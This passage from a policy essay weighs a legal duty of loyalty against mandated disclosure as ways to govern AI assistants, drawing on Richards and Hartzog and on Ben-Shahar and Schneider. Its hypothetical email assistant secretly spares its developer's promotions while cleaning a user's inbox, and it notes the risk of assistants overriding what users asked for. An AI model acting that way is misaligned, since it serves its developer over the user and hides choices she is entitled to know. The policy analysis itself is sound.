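OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these rules for their own models and can change them. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog instead propose a legal duty that would forbid companies to process data or design digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them with their data. They wrote about technology companies in general, but the duty would suit assistants well because it applies to the company that designs the tool, whether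 or not a program can be a legal agent.

Such a duty could apply to the email company that secretly protects its own promotions. The company would have to choose among the possible readings of "clean up my inbox" for the user's benefit, as the *Restatement* requires of a legal agent. It couldn't defend itself merely by showing that the request was ambiguous.

A law could instead require the company to disclose its choices. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider criticize that approach in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that a single disclosure often contains more than people can absorb, and that even short ones compete for attention with all the others people receive. If the assistant explained its decision about each of the 4,000 newsletters in the inbox and the user spent two seconds on each explanation, she would need more than two hours to read them all, enough time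 to clean up the inbox herself.

This is a strong objection to disclosing everything, but it applies much less to a short list of important choices. An assistant could report any action it can't undo, any part of the request it didn't carry out, and any choice that could benefit its developer or another business. For most errands, that would take a sentence or two. A duty of loyalty would also protect a user who doesn't read even that much, since the company would still owe her that duty.

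But loyalty is a vague standard, and courts would apply it only after something had gone wrong. It could also lead companies to put their own idea of a user's best interests above what she asked for, which both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models not to do. It mainly deals with conflicts of interest. A court could fairly easily find the email company disloyal for protecting its promotions, but it would be harder to find disloyalty if the assistant archived the school bulletin, because the company gained nothing from the mistake and may simply have guessed wrong.
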